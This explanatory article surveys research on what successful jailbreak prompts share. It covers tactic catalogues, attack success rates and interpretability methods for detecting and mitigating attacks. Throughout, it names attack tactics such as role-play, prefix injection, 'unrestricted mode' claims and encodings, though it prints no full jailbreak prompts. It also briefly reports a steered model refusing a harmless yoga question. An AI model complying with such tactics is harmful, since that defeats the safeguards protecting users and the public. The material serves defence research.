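# How Researchers Find What Jailbreak Prompts Have in Common: Tactic Catalogues and Feature Discovery

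## Jailbreak prompts and three senses in which they can be alike

A jailbreak prompt is a request worded so that a language model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Such prompts have circulated on social media since the first release of ChatGPT, and researchers now collect thousands of them to find out what the successful ones have in common. The answer matters most to people who build defences, because they have to stop future attacks but can train only on existing ones. Two prompts may use the same disguise, cause the same change inside the model, or succeed for the same reason, and prompts that are alike in one of these senses can differ in the others.

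### Safety training and the ways around it

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, describe the aim as assigning a probability to every possible sequence. This stage doesn't teach the model to decline harmful requests, so developers add safety training, which uses human preferences or feedback from other AI systems to make the model more likely to decline. A reply that does so is called a refusal. Refusals tend to use stock phrases ("I'm sorry", "As an AI"), and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compiled a list of these phrases to count refusals automatically.

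*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early formal definition of a jailbreak attack. The definition starts with a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour, meaning anything that safety training teaches the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic response to P. The model may refuse P′, answer P, or do something unclear, such as explaining how to make a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. The accuracy of the answer does not affect the scoring. The paper also distinguishes jailbreaks, which draw out something the model is able to do, from most older work on adversarial examples, which studies inputs that cause a model to make mistakes.

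In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues sort attacks into wrappers and re-writers. A wrapper puts a template around the request without changing its wording, so the same template fits any number of requests. A re-writer paraphrases or replaces the request, often with the help of a language model. Researchers can compare what the model computes on the same words with and without a wrapper's template, but they can't do this when an attack fully rewrites the request.

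Some attacks contain no disguise that a person could describe. An optimization algorithm such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adjusts a string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text, until the string makes a compliant reply likely when it follows the request. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, included GCG suffixes tailored to a single prompt and model, and no reader can make sense of them. What a reader can say is that such a string looks unlike ordinary writing, and perplexity puts a number on that impression. A language model gives each token $t_i$ a probability in view of the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

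$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is low for text the model predicts well and high for gibberish. Some defences reject prompts with high perplexity, but they are unlikely to catch a request inside a fluent story.

To compare attacks, researchers use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For a jailbreak type $j$, Ball and colleagues write it as

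$$\text{ASR}^{j} = \frac{n^{j}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n^{j}_{\text{total}}}$$

Successful jailbreaks are hard to count because a judge, usually another language model, decides which answers qualify, and judges make mistakes. One attack that splits the request into pieces scored about 85% against the model Qwen 14B, until Ball and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was often just repeating the harmful question. Results also vary by chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares ten independent answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest. Success also depends heavily on the target model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The median method succeeded 2%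 of the time against a small Llama model and 26% of the time against a Mistral model, where the best method passed 90%. Researchers looking for what "successful jailbreaks" share are therefore always studying prompts that succeeded on a particular model, according to a particular judge.

### Same tactic, same internal change, same cause

The similarity readers notice first is in the text. A tactic is a named way of disguising or justifying a request that someone can point to on the page, such as role-play, encoding or an appeal to authority. Hand-made categories of jailbreaks largely group prompts by tactic, which requires no access to the model's internals. However, a GCG suffix has no tactic in this sense beyond being a GCG suffix.

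Two jailbreaks can also be alike in their internal change, meaning that they move the model's activations the same way. Activations are the list of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, often thousands, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) sets out the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode many human-interpretable concepts as directions. Ball and colleagues measure the internal change by subtracting the activations on the plain version of a request from those on the jailbreak version.

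A common cause is harder to establish. A jailbreak changes many activations, and most of those changes may not affect whether the model complies. A change counts as a cause if undoing it alone makes the model refuse again. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal for a particular prompt.

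Wei and colleagues propose two causes of jailbreaks that lie in the model's training. In competing objectives, the prompt forces a choice between refusing and doing something else that training rewards, such as following instructions. In mismatched generalization, the prompt takes a form that the model can handle from its general training but that safety training never covered. The standard example is text in an unusual encoding. They tested the first idea by editing prompts. One attack dictates the opening words of the reply, and when they replaced those words with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is decent evidence that the wording mattered, but it doesn't show how the wording affected the model's internal processing. Two prompts could both exploit competing objectives through different processes inside the model.

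Suppose a cinema trains its chatbot not to tell visitors how films end. One visitor asks for a short story in which an usher describes a film's last scene to a colleague. Another asks for a story in which a grandfather tells the whole film to a child at bedtime. The chatbot gives away the ending in both cases. The prompts use the same tactic, since each places the refused request inside a story. An engineer then looks at the chatbot's activations and finds that both prompts also shifted them in the same direction, one associated with fiction. When she cancels that shift and runs the prompts again, the chatbot refuses the usher story but still gives away the ending in the grandfather story. It refuses that one only after she cancels a different shift, associated with talking kindly to children. The prompts shared a tactic and an internal change, but the chatbot complied with them for different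 reasons.

Prompts that use different tactics can also work in the same way. A visitor who types the plain question in Morse code tells no story, but the change that causes the chatbot to comply might be the same as in the usher example.

Real jailbreaks also seem to be alike in one sense but not in another. Ball and colleagues caution that prompts with similar meanings need not work through similar internal processes, and they report jailbreaks with very different wording that appear to share an internal change. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's activations for how harmful a request is and another for refusal. With persuasive rewrites, the activations sometimes fell on the harmless side. With optimized suffixes and templates, the refusal signal generally weakened, but in some cases the activations still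 fell on the harmful side. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that even a single tactic works for different reasons depending on whether the request concerns, say, violence or a cyberattack.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "feature". A text feature is a short statement about a prompt that a reader or a language model can judge true or false, such as "the request sits inside a story". *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way. It labels 35,000 jailbreak attempts with 37 human-readable prompt features, though one of them, "Number of Task Steps", is a count rather than a true-or-false statement.

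An internal feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Kirch and colleagues use "feature" in a similar sense, although their title refers to "features in prompts". Their features are patterns in the activations that a model computes while it reads the prompt, and some of these patterns are too complicated for a single direction to capture. Comparing their results with a list of 37 text features would therefore mean comparing two different kinds of object.

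Even people who study activations use the word "feature" differently. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use "feature" for one of the numbers that represent an input and "concept" for the description in words. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reserves "feature" for a concept that the model actually uses, and calls a direction learned by a separate network a "latent", which may or may not encode such a concept. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise treats a latent as belonging to the separate network, not to the data.

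A text feature and an internal feature can occur together. For example, a direction might be strongly present on exactly those prompts that contain a story. Researchers have to test this on many prompts, because giving a direction a label such as "fiction" doesn't show that the two match.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, using the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their simplest probe learns a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $w_0$, and outputs $\text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + w_0)$, a number between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

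To train a probe, a researcher has to know beforehand which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without that knowledge. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Assogba and colleagues give the standard form:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

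The encoder, on the left, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, with about 65,000 entries in the smallest SAE that they use. The function $\sigma$ helps to set most entries to zero; one version keeps only the K largest. Each entry is a latent, active on some tokens and zero on the rest. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active latent by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, an approximation of the original. A common training objective is to minimize

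$$\|\hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes having too much active at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives more zeros.

Peng and colleagues explain that SAEs are designed this way because a whole body of text touches on a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence touches on few. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, whereas an SAE's latents often respond to one. Early examples included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Latents are named afterwards by a person or, more often these days, a language model, which reads the texts on which a latent is most active, compares them with texts on which it is inactive, and proposes what the first group has in common. Another round of labelling can then score how well the description fits.

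Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show that whether a latent in one matches a latent in the other also depends on what one compares, such as their directions, the inputs on which they are active or their effects on the model's output. They prove that, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can have identical directions without ever being active together, and latents with unrelated directions can always be active together. A claim to have found the same latent in two SAEs is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states which comparison they used.

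Probes and SAEs only read activations, so researchers have to change the activations to find out what a direction does. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of the direction while the model runs and look at how the output changes. Arditi and colleagues added a direction associated with refusal and asked a Gemma model for three health benefits of yoga. The model refused, and its response described yoga as potentially dangerous. Kumar and Ahuja point out that the multiple must be chosen carefully, because a small one may do nothing and a large one can produce nonsense.

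Activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from another to show which ones affect the output. The replacement values come from a real run of the model, so researchers do less guessing about how large a change to make. Matching tokens between the two prompts is awkward because a jailbreak prompt and the plain request rarely have the same length. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. They concede that this matching is arbitrary, though other schemes gave them much the same results.

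### Why unseen attacks are the test

*DoubtProbe* (2026) identifies coverage as the core limitation of detectors that learn from curated attack data, because the set of possible jailbreaks is open-ended, changes quickly and can't be listed in advance. Which attacks a defence misses depends on the kind of likeness it relies on. A filter that has learned tactics from the text has a fair chance of catching a new attack that reuses an old tactic. It is much less likely to catch a new tactic, even one that leads to a familiar change inside the model. A defence that acts on that internal change would catch the new tactic, but it would still fail where something else causes the model to comply and the change only accompanies compliance.

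Kirch and colleagues point out that if the same internal features underlie all jailbreaks, a simple defence could work against all of them, but if each family of attacks has its own features, defences will have to be more adaptive. Researchers can test this by holding some attacks out of training and evaluating on them, and the evidence is mixed. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict whether an attack would succeed often did no better than guessing on a held-out attack, while Assogba and colleagues tuned a steering defence on five wrapper attacks and found that it also worked against re-writers. These results need not contradict each other, since predicting whether an attack will succeed is a different task from pushing the model back towards refusal.

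## Hand-built catalogues of attack tactics

To hold one kind of attack out of training, researchers must first decide which prompts belong to that kind. They have mostly done this by hand, reading jailbreak prompts and sorting them. The result is a tactic catalogue, a list or hierarchy of tactics with a definition for each. Many papers call it a taxonomy.

### From a pile of prompts to a list of tactics

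Researchers build these catalogues much as social scientists analyse interview transcripts. They collect prompts, read them and attach a short label, or code, to each trick they notice. They might write "asks the model to act as a hacker" beside one prompt and "gives the model a villain's name" beside another. They then merge codes that seem to describe the same trick, define the resulting categories, and go through the prompts again to sort them into those categories. If a prompt fits no category, or fits two equally well, they revise the definitions and sort again.

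Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, describe this process in unusual detail. They built a taxonomy for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and first decided to organize it by how the attacker alters a single prompt. They searched the research literature from 2015 to 2025 and added lists that practitioners keep on GitHub, because several important tricks had circulated there before anyone published a paper on them. They drafted a hierarchy from what they already knew, placed the collected attacks in it and looked for the ones that fitted badly. They repeated this until a round required no new branches, splits or mergers and every attack had exactly one place. The hierarchy also had to stay small enough for practitioners to use, a rule they acknowledge is subjective.

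A catalogue built this way covers the attacks in the collection because its builders revise it until it does. How well it covers other attacks depends on how the collection was assembled.

### Early catalogues, and a proposal from theory

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts into ten patterns under three types. One type is pretending, which includes asking the model to play a character. Another is privilege escalation, in which the attacker tells the model that it is running in a special mode with fewer rules. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2024), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, borrowed from linguistics to sort techniques by the level of language at which they work, such as spelling or word choice.

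Different catalogues can put the same prompt under different headings. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) compares older catalogues with its own and matches its category for role-play and fiction to "pretending" in Liu's, "cognitive hacking" in Rao's and "virtualization" in a third.

Wei and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from an account of how developers train models. From it they proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which they then used to design attacks. Later researchers turned these proposed causes into categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts published attacks into four classes: competing objectives, mismatched generalization, lack of robustness, and attacks that mix these. Giarrusso and colleagues equate two of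 their categories with the causes Wei and colleagues proposed.

Using these terms as catalogue headings changes what they mean. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization as a hypothesis about gaps in safety training. A coder who files a prompt under that heading because it contains an unusual encoding has identified the encoding but hasn't checked what the safety training covered, so the explanation implied by the heading may not be right for that model.

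### Seven families from a classroom challenge

Giarrusso and colleagues got their prompts from a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting gender bias to making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts each. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the dialogues.

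The researchers took their categories from earlier catalogues, refined them using what they saw in the challenge, and labelled every dialogue by hand. The taxonomy has three levels, with seven families at the top. The researchers use "data poisoning" to mean planting material in the conversation, though in machine learning the term usually means tampering with training data.

| Family | What the prompts do | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
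|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plant false premises or examples, or escalate step by step | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Give the model a role or place the request in a scenario | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argue, flatter, claim authority or apply pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Bury or split the request within a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
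| Goal conflict | Set other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claim that the model is in an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Change how the request is written | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Outside the families:* automatic attacks | Reuse strings that an algorithm found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *Outside the families:* no technique | Ask directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

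Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, appearing in 51.0% of dialogues. Every family did better than asking directly, although encoding did so by only three percentage points.

The success rates are harder to interpret than the popularity figures because most dialogues carry several labels. The successes for the seven families add up to 311, but only 185 dialogues succeeded. If a student combined role-play with an instruction never to refuse, and the model complied, the success counted for both families. The table cannot show which tactic mattered, or whether both were necessary.

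The ranking is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these counts are about 13% to 23% for data poisoning and about 6% to 15% for encoding, so even the intervals for the top and bottom families overlap. Some of the differences may come from the tasks. Attempts to make the model break an arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, which Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge skewed the overall results. The students also chose their own tactics, and the better attackers may have preferred certain ones.

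A family's average success rate can also hide large differences between its techniques. Prefix injection, which includes dictating the first words of the reply, belongs to the goal-conflict family. Combined attacks that used it succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the family as a whole. A developer who saw only the family figure might give low priority to one of the most effective techniques in the challenge.

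Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy helps detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak dialogues and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the instructions. Adding the taxonomy produced 13 new detections and lost 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, all 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so the experiment did not measure false alarms, and a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize the attacks, or the long list of attacks may have made it more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak.

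A second test gives some reason to favour the more mundane explanation. GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each dialogue, and the researchers counted how many of the hand-assigned labels it found. Its average recall at the family level rose only from 0.22 without the catalogue to 0.26 with it. GPT-5 therefore still missed roughly three quarters of the families the human coders had marked, though that could also mean the human labels are hard for anyone else to reproduce.

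### The MLCommons taxonomy

The MLCommons taxonomy covers attacks that fit in a single prompt and divides them into four families. Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in another form, such as a code, unusual characters or a structured data format. Overt carriers are open attempts to override the rules, for instance by assigning the model a persona. Composition and ordering relies on how the prompt is arranged, as when the attacker puts harmless context before a harmful request. The hierarchy has eight categories below these families and seventeen mechanisms, called leaves, at the lowest level.

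Maple and colleagues require each attack to be placed in exactly one leaf of their taxonomy, according to its dominant mechanism. They want independent annotators to classify the same prompt the same way, and they argue that overlapping categories inflate coverage figures and make successive versions of a benchmark hard to compare. This is one of six requirements they set for a benchmark taxonomy. By their own assessment, their taxonomy meets all six, and none of the eight earlier schemes meets more than three. Hong and colleagues' 2025 systematization of prompt security, which produced the JailbreakDB dataset, meets two. The requirements concern what a benchmark needs, so a low score doesn't show that a catalogue describes jailbreaks badly.

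The two catalogues classify some attacks differently. The MLCommons taxonomy puts strings found by an optimization algorithm under perturbation. Giarrusso and colleagues excluded attacks that relied mainly on such strings from their seven families because they considered automation a separate dimension. Both choices are reasonable, but success rates for "obfuscation" in the two catalogues would describe different sets of prompts.

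### One label or several

Suppose a visitor tells the cinema chatbot, which must not reveal how films end, to play a retired projectionist. She also claims to have produced the film and writes her question in Morse code. Under the scheme from Rome, a coder would mark three families: impersonation for the projectionist, persuasion for the claim to be the producer, and encoding for the Morse code. Under the MLCommons scheme, the persona is an overt carrier and the Morse code is an encoding, and the coder must choose one category based on the prompt's dominant mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, the current version of the taxonomy excludes the prompt.

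If each prompt gets only one label, each success counts once and the categories' shares add up to 100%. But a coder who decides that the persona dominates is judging which part of the prompt makes it succeed, and that may not be clear from the text alone. With several labels, the coder can record every tactic in the prompt, but the same success is then counted in more than one category, as in the Rome results.

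Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training, but the two kinds of attack share many tactics, including personas and bans on refusing. PIAtlas has six classes, which coders apply to spans, the shortest stretches of text that change one aspect of the prompt. Each span normally gets one class, but a prompt can have several because it gets the classes of all its spans. The cinema prompt would get scenario framing for the role given to the chatbot, social engineering for the visitor's claim about herself, and obfuscation for the Morse code.

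When they applied this scheme to 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, the median template had two classes and three finer techniques, and only 38.3% had a single class. The scheme makes combinations fairly easy to find, because one class covers commands and overrides, which can accompany almost any other trick. Even so, if jailbreaks resemble these templates, researchers who allow only one label per prompt must often choose between classes or discard the prompt. Discarding these prompts could matter for defence, since combinations can be effective. In Rome, pairing prefix injection with a legitimate objective alongside the harmful one succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues, more than twice the overall rate.

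### Whether two coders would agree

Definitions are only useful if different people apply them in the same way. The obvious check is to have two people label the same prompts and count how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder labelled prompts at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

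Suppose two coders read 100 prompts and decide whether each one uses role-play. The first says yes to 60 prompts and the second to 50. They both say yes to 45 and both say no to 35, so they agree on 80 prompts and $p_o = 0.80$. By chance they would both say yes with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and both say no with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, which gives $p_e = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$.

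Suppose they now look for ciphers, which are rarer. Each coder marks 10 prompts, but only 5 of these are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 prompts, a higher rate than before. But chance agreement is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa drops to about 0.44. Most of the agreement comes from prompts that obviously contain no cipher. Catalogues contain many rare tactics, so high raw agreement can hide a category that coders can't apply reliably. Where prompts carry several labels, researchers can calculate a separate kappa for each tactic.

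Published figures for agreement between annotators are hard to find for the catalogues discussed here. The main text of *Guarding the Guardrails* gives none for its hand-assigned labels. Maple and colleagues call such agreement a prerequisite for meaningful analysis. Their rule of one leaf per attack should make agreement easier to reach, but two coders can still disagree about which mechanism is dominant. In the benchmark that followed, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement among human raters than they expected. Those raters judged whether the models' answers were harmful, so their agreement is little evidence of how consistently annotators assign tactic labels.

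Damianakis and Psounis report agreement as micro-F1 rather than kappa. A language model labelled their prompts and quoted the words behind each label, and the first author labelled 300 of the same prompts without seeing the model's answers. Micro-F1 is twice the number of labels that both assigned, divided by the total number of labels from both. It was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. These scores are high, but micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, and it is easy to match on a very common class. The first author had also helped to write the definitions, so comparing two outsiders working from the written guide would be a harder test.

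They also checked the classes without relying on a coder. They instructed a text encoder, a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, to represent how a prompt is built and ignore what it asks for. They then grouped similar prompts automatically. Agreement between these groups and the PIAtlas classes was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without the instruction, agreement was clearly lower. The classes therefore seem to follow real patterns in the text, though a good part of the sorting still depends on where the taxonomy draws its boundaries.

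### How the source of prompts shapes a catalogue

A 2026 study that drew largely on expert red-teamers collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. In the Rome challenge, students used encoding or obfuscation of any kind in only about 10% of dialogues. A catalogue built from the experts' prompts would probably divide ciphers into several categories and might treat role-play as a minor variant, while one built from the students' prompts would do the reverse. The students had little reason to try ciphers because they had two hours and a small model that may not have been able to read many of them. Experts who face strong filters have good reason to disguise the request itself.

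The MLCommons taxonomy gives prevalence values for its mechanisms, which measure how often each one appears in the evidence used to build the taxonomy. That evidence is mostly research papers and curated lists, so a tactic that researchers like to write about will look common even if few attackers use it. The taxonomy also leaves out attacks spread over several turns, although step-by-step escalation belongs to the family with the highest success rate of the seven families from Rome.

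Damianakis and Psounis compared benchmark templates with a sample of 4,000 submissions from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants attacked a system with a live defence and could adapt when they failed. The contestants favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks underrepresent, so a filter that does well on the benchmarks has had little exposure to the methods people choose when a defence blocks their first attempts. However, only about 2% of the distinct submissions in this contest and one other achieved their goal, so a catalogue built from contest data mostly describes attacks that failed.

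Larger collections help with some of this. A cataloguer working from a few dozen prompts can easily miss a rare tactic. WildTeaming, a project that searches for tactics automatically, used 35 hand-identified tactics only as a starting point. But a large collection can still reflect the biases of its sources. PICorpus, the collection behind PIAtlas, holds over 440,000 attack instructions, but its builders warn that English is overrepresented and that the largest known collections remain private.

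### Prevalence, coverage and causes

A hand-built catalogue can support claims about how common each tactic is in the source of its prompts, provided its builders state what that source was. It can also show which known attacks a test leaves out. Maple and colleagues used the MLCommons taxonomy to check coverage when they chose attacks for the benchmark. They implemented twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, and applied them to 264 harmful requests on eight open-weight models. They dropped one attack from the analysis because their automated evaluator couldn't handle it.

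The benchmark improves on the Rome data by holding the request fixed. Each model received both the plain request and transformed versions of it, and the transformations raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The most successful categories were role-play and template jailbreaks, along with wrappers and schemas, which place the request inside a structured format. But the benchmark has only eleven attacks in eight categories, so most categories contain just one or two, and the ranking could change with a different choice of attacks. The researchers had also tuned each attack for high success on three development models, one of which was also among the eight test models.

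Even a firm ranking would not explain what caused the results. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. They also suggest that the evaluator may have misjudged the answers. The same tactic label fits all of these explanations, but a developer would respond to each one differently.

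Cataloguers often describe their categories as mechanisms. In the MLCommons taxonomy, a mechanism is a way of altering a prompt, and membership depends only on what a reader can observe in the text. Damianakis and Psounis go further and link each of their six classes to a decision the model makes, such as judging where an instruction comes from or whether there is good reason to comply. They present this as a simplified account of behaviour and make no claim about the model's architecture. They say they would merge two classes if models turned out to handle both aspects in a single decision, which researchers can't establish by reading more prompts.

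## Tactics mined by language models from chat logs and papers

A person can carefully read a few hundred jailbreak prompts, but public chat logs contain many thousands. Some researchers therefore have a language model name the tactics in each prompt, as a human coder would. This produces much larger catalogues, but they depend on the wording that one model tends to use.

### How WildTeaming reads chat logs

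*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024) took its prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Unlike the students in Rome, the users in these logs were not told to attack anything, so the logs should show what people try on their own.

The researchers began with the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply. Many of these contained blunt requests. To remove them, the researchers gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the ones that drew a harmful answer according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. Presumably, even this model would refuse a blunt request. About 16,850 prompts remained.

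This filter affects which tactics the catalogue can contain. It would have discarded a request in a cipher that Tulu2-7B couldn't read, because the model would have given no harmful answer. The catalogue therefore probably has few encodings that only stronger models can decode. The filter also keeps any plain request that Tulu2-7B failed to refuse. It seems to have kept some, because the tactics that the researchers then wrote down include asking politely and making a harmful request that is merely unusual.

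The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 seed tactics, each with a name and a definition. Many, such as giving the model a personality or telling it to ignore earlier instructions, would fit easily into the hand-built catalogues. Others are much narrower. Four differ only in whether the request sits inside a conversation, a play script, a JSON file or a CSV file.

GPT-4 analyzed the remaining prompts in two steps. It first wrote out the plain request hidden in each prompt. It then compared that request with the full prompt and listed the tactics that turned the request into the prompt. For each tactic, it copied the relevant excerpt and gave a reason for the label. It could propose a new tactic, with a one-sentence definition, only if nothing similar was on the list.

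In the cinema example, a visitor might ask for a story in which an usher describes the last scene, and add that she needs it for a film-studies class. GPT-4 would reduce this to "How does the film end?" and match the usher to the seed tactic of placing a request in a detailed context. The film-studies class is harder to classify, because it could fall under the seed tactic of giving a request a good moral purpose or need a new tactic for education. The excerpt appears beside the label, so a reader can at least see which words were classified.

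GPT-4 found 105,438 tactic mentions in the 16,854 prompts, or 6.26 per prompt. Its instructions encouraged long lists by telling it to be exhaustive and including a worked example that listed five tactics for a prompt of a few sentences. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on samples from three public safety-training datasets that they consider short on adversarial prompts, and it still found about two tactics per prompt. Some of those prompts may contain real tricks, but a couple of the six tactics in a typical chat-log prompt could be things GPT-4 would find in almost any harmful request.

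### Merging the descriptions

Since GPT-4 often described the same trick in different words, the researchers had to merge duplicates. They compared the definitions and ignored the names, because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition. A text encoder turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers in which sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

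$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.75, the definitions fell into 5,688 clusters.

A stricter threshold would have split near-synonyms into more clusters, and a looser one would have produced fewer. The total is therefore closer to a count of distinguishable phrasings than of ways to jailbreak a model. Some of the published sample clusters look right, such as one that gathers seven ways of saying that the prompt puts the request in a fictional setting. But another, about playing a rule-breaking character, includes a definition about threatening the model's existence, which a human coder would more likely classify as pressure. Some common clusters, such as the one for assigning the model a sexual character,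 describe what users wanted as well as how they disguised it.

Still, the mining found tactics that Jiang and colleagues say nobody had systematically documented. Users put a content warning before the harmful material, blamed the model in advance for not complying, or claimed that everyone affected had consented. In a catalogue with seven families, all of these would probably fall under persuasion or fiction. The 20 largest clusters account for only a small fraction of all mentions, so someone reading a few hundred prompts would miss most of the rare tactics.

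### Are chat logs more varied than other sources?

Jiang and colleagues claim that chat logs contain the richest set of distinct tactics of any source they examined. They ran the same procedure on several other sources. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts named after the "Do Anything Now" persona, and TrustLLM is a benchmark that includes jailbreak templates. In PAIR and its extension TAP, a language model keeps revising an attack until it works. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion. HH-RLHF is one of the three safety-training datasets. The last column below gives the number of clusters divided by the number of prompts.

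| Source | Prompts | Clusters | Mentions per prompt | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.49 | 0.32 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.93 | 0.43 |
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 | 0.34 |
| DAN | 666 | 510 | 6.57 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 280 | 3.24 | 0.20 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 | 0.30 |
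| HH-RLHF | 500 | 66 | 1.77 | 0.13 |

The researchers found 5,688 clusters in the chat logs and 162 in the PAIR prompts, but they searched 42 times as many prompts from the logs as from PAIR. Per prompt, PAIR yielded slightly more clusters than the logs, and DAN yielded more than twice as many as the logs.

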